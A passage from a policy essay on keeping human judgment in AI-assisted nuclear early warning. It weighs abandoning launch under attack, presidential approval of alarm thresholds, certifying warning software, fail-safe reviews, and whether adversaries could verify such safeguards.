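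Agahi suggests using AI to look for patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. Such a program would show officers reasons for doubt that they might otherwise miss, though it could also misclassify a real attack as a malfunction. It would be safest if it only added to the readings and could not remove anything from the screen.

### Giving up launch under attack

A president who decided never to launch on warning would gain more time than any software could save. A false alarm would become clear within about half an hour, when no missiles landed. The president would no longer have to judge the warning in minutes, so it would matter much less if officers had deferred to the machine.

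The main objection is that waiting could invite an attack. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos. An enemy planning to destroy them has to consider that they may be launched before its warheads arrive. If it knew that they would stay in the ground, it could plan to destroy them with about 800 warheads, two for each silo. It might also kill the president and cut the links to the forces, so that nobody could order a reply. Supporters of prompt launch add that these possibilities might tempt an enemy to strike first in a crisis.

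The counterargument is that submarines at sea, which carry more warheads than the silo missiles, would survive. An attacker who destroyed every silo would still face devastating retaliation, and could not count on the Americans keeping their promise to wait, because the silo missiles could still launch within minutes. Governments can also protect their ability to retaliate without speeding up the decision, by making command posts and communications harder to destroy and by naming successors in advance.

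Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much the silo missiles add to the deterrence that submarines provide. The objection would be stronger if submarines became easier to find, because an American promise to wait would be much more dangerous if an enemy could destroy the submarines as well as the silos. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could weaken a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

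Giving up launch under attack would reduce the total danger if it lowered the risk of a mistaken launch by more than it raised the risk of a deliberate attack, assuming the two would be about equally catastrophic. Nobody can measure either risk. The added risk of attack looks small in peacetime, when relations are calm and submarines are well hidden. The case for giving up launch under attack is weaker in a severe crisis, when an enemy might think war was coming anyway, but false alarms are also most dangerous then.

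A government could also keep the option to launch under attack but rely on it less. In his 2013 nuclear guidance, Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of such launches while keeping the ability to carry them out. Later administrations kept the option.

A current Pentagon review might reopen the question. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), which cites NBC News, Undersecretary Elbridge Colby wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation," meaning massive strikes to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Losing the silo missiles would then matter less, so a president should demand stronger proof before launching them. But the Pentagon is also looking for more credible regional nuclear options, and no reporting on the review suggests that Colby plans to give up launch under attack.

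### Rules for designers

The *Vincennes* shooting and the *McCain* collision are good reasons to let users test a design before it is final. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends tests that are as realistic as possible, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. FORGE arrives in installments, which gives warning crews a chance to reject a confusing screen before the next installment.

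Even a well-designed system needs good procedures. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and find that the two services used automation very differently because of their training and doctrine. The Army tended to trust the system and the Navy tended to trust the crew, and both shot down aircraft by mistake.

The alarm threshold needs a different kind of rule because setting it requires a value judgment that engineers have no special authority to make. Elected officials could decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and engineers could then calculate the threshold. A likely place for this is the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials that approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. The Federation's memo proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to the council.

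Presidential approval would have limits. A threshold would have to stay secret, or an enemy could design an attack to stay below it. The chain also contains several thresholds, from the filter that removes false tracks to the officer's rating of high confidence, and approving one would give the president little control if a contractor could change the others. Still, a president who had approved the settings would know before any crisis how strongly those settings favored reporting.

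### Who could certify a system for an event that has never happened

The nearest precedent for checking warning software is the way the United States checks its nuclear warheads, which it has not tested by explosion since 1992. Every year the directors of its three weapons laboratories assess whether the warheads would still work, using simulations, inspections of aging parts and the records of more than 1,000 past explosions. Warning software has no comparable record of past mass attacks to check simulations against, and unlike a warhead, it faces an opponent who is trying to deceive it.

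No examiner could therefore honestly certify that a system will recognize every mass attack. An examiner could certify a narrower claim, for example that crews catch a particular kind of false alarm, such as test data on the live display or sunlight on clouds. If crews rejected 29 of these alarms in a row, examiners could be 95 percent confident that the crews would reject more than 90 percent of them, because crews with a lower rate would rarely reject that many in a row. Testing crews this way is far more practical than running a machine through thousands of simulated crises. The exercises would also have to include simulated attacks.

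Examiners could also switch off the AI without notice and see whether officers can still judge a warning. Neither test would show how crews handle a false alarm that nobody has imagined.

The Federation's memo proposes that the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command carry out the assessments. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it is also developing AI decision-support tools, so it would be assessing its own projects. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester is more independent and found serious problems with Patriot. But the tester could not make the Army fix them, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the tester's office to cut its staff by about half. An independent certifier would need both the technical skill to judge a system and the power to keep it out of service.

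### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Fail-safe reviews are regular, independent studies of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, unauthorized or mistaken use of its weapons. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions.

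Such a review would cover intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and nuclear command, so it might have found a weakness like the one behind the report on the Chinese ship. A commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed US nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered a new review in the defense act for fiscal 2022, before language models came into wide use. Contractors can update software every few weeks, but a commission may take a year or more to report, so a review would give better protection if a major software change triggered one automatically.

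The Arms Control Association concentrates on agreements between governments. The summary of its November article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards." Kimball had listed some in July, in remarks the association published. Kimball wants "firebreaks," automatic barriers that stop a system from taking any step toward nuclear use without human approval. Early-warning algorithms would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and AI would not choose targets for nuclear war plans or for strikes during a war. In September Kimball added independent audits.

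Physical separation would stop a program from sending a launch order, but it would not stop a false assessment from reaching the president, because people deliver it. The ban on AI targeting would do more for effective control because human planners would write the options, but it conflicts with Strategic Command's wish to produce new options in minutes.

At the association's September event, Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said the main danger arises earlier in the process, from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true." Auditing only the nuclear systems would not address this danger, because those beliefs could come from an ordinary intelligence report. Shanahan hoped that the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would start turning the Biden–Xi principle into concrete measures.

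### What governments had adopted by December 2026

No nuclear-armed government has publicly adopted any of these safeguards as a rule for AI in nuclear warning. Existing commitments are mostly pledges, along with a United States statute about carrying out the president's decisions. Russia told the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. Mentioning judgment goes beyond most pledges, but Russia did not explain what that judgment requires.

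In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers conventional as well as nuclear decisions, so it is broader than the Biden–Xi understanding. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. As worded, it would count an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds as involved.

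The United States may loosen its rules for the steps before a launch decision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 led to a 90-day update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax requirements for human judgment in non-lethal or lower-risk uses while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. The directive concerns weapons, so it may not apply to warning software. By the same reasoning, though, warning software would face the looser requirements, because it only reports an attack and does not itself kill anyone.

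### What an adversary could check

The Federation's memo warns that countries may be unable to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. Satellites can count silos and submarines in port, but they cannot show whether an officer reads the raw data before seeing the software's assessment. Inspectors who examined the code might find weaknesses to exploit, and the host country could install a different version after they left.

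| Safeguard | Who would have to act | Could an adversary check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with false and true alarms | Warning commands | No, though it might observe some exercises |
| Separate path for sensor data | Military buyers and commands | No |
| No launch under attack | The president | Only if missiles were physically slower to launch |
| Approved alarm thresholds | Senior officials | No |
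| Independent certification or review | Legislature or defense ministry | It could confirm that a review took place, not what it found |
| AI disconnected from launch authority | Military buyers and commands | No, without intrusive inspection |

A government could make launch under attack harder by storing warheads away from missiles or blocking silo doors with heavy equipment, and inspectors could check either step. But if both sides hurried to make their missiles ready to launch again in a crisis, each might mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack.

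Kimball's proposal that nuclear powers report regularly to a group of experts could commit governments to definitions and expose contradictions between what they report and what their generals tell legislatures, though it would not prove that the reports were true. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept, which suggests that they have settled little so far.

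Verification matters most for safeguards meant to reassure someone else. If China cannot confirm that American warning software has a human check, the check will not make Chinese leaders less afraid of a sudden launch. But most of these safeguards also protect a government from its own mistakes, whatever an adversary believes. The United States could show its warning officers separate radar data, or run exercises with false alarms, without signing a treaty or telling anyone.
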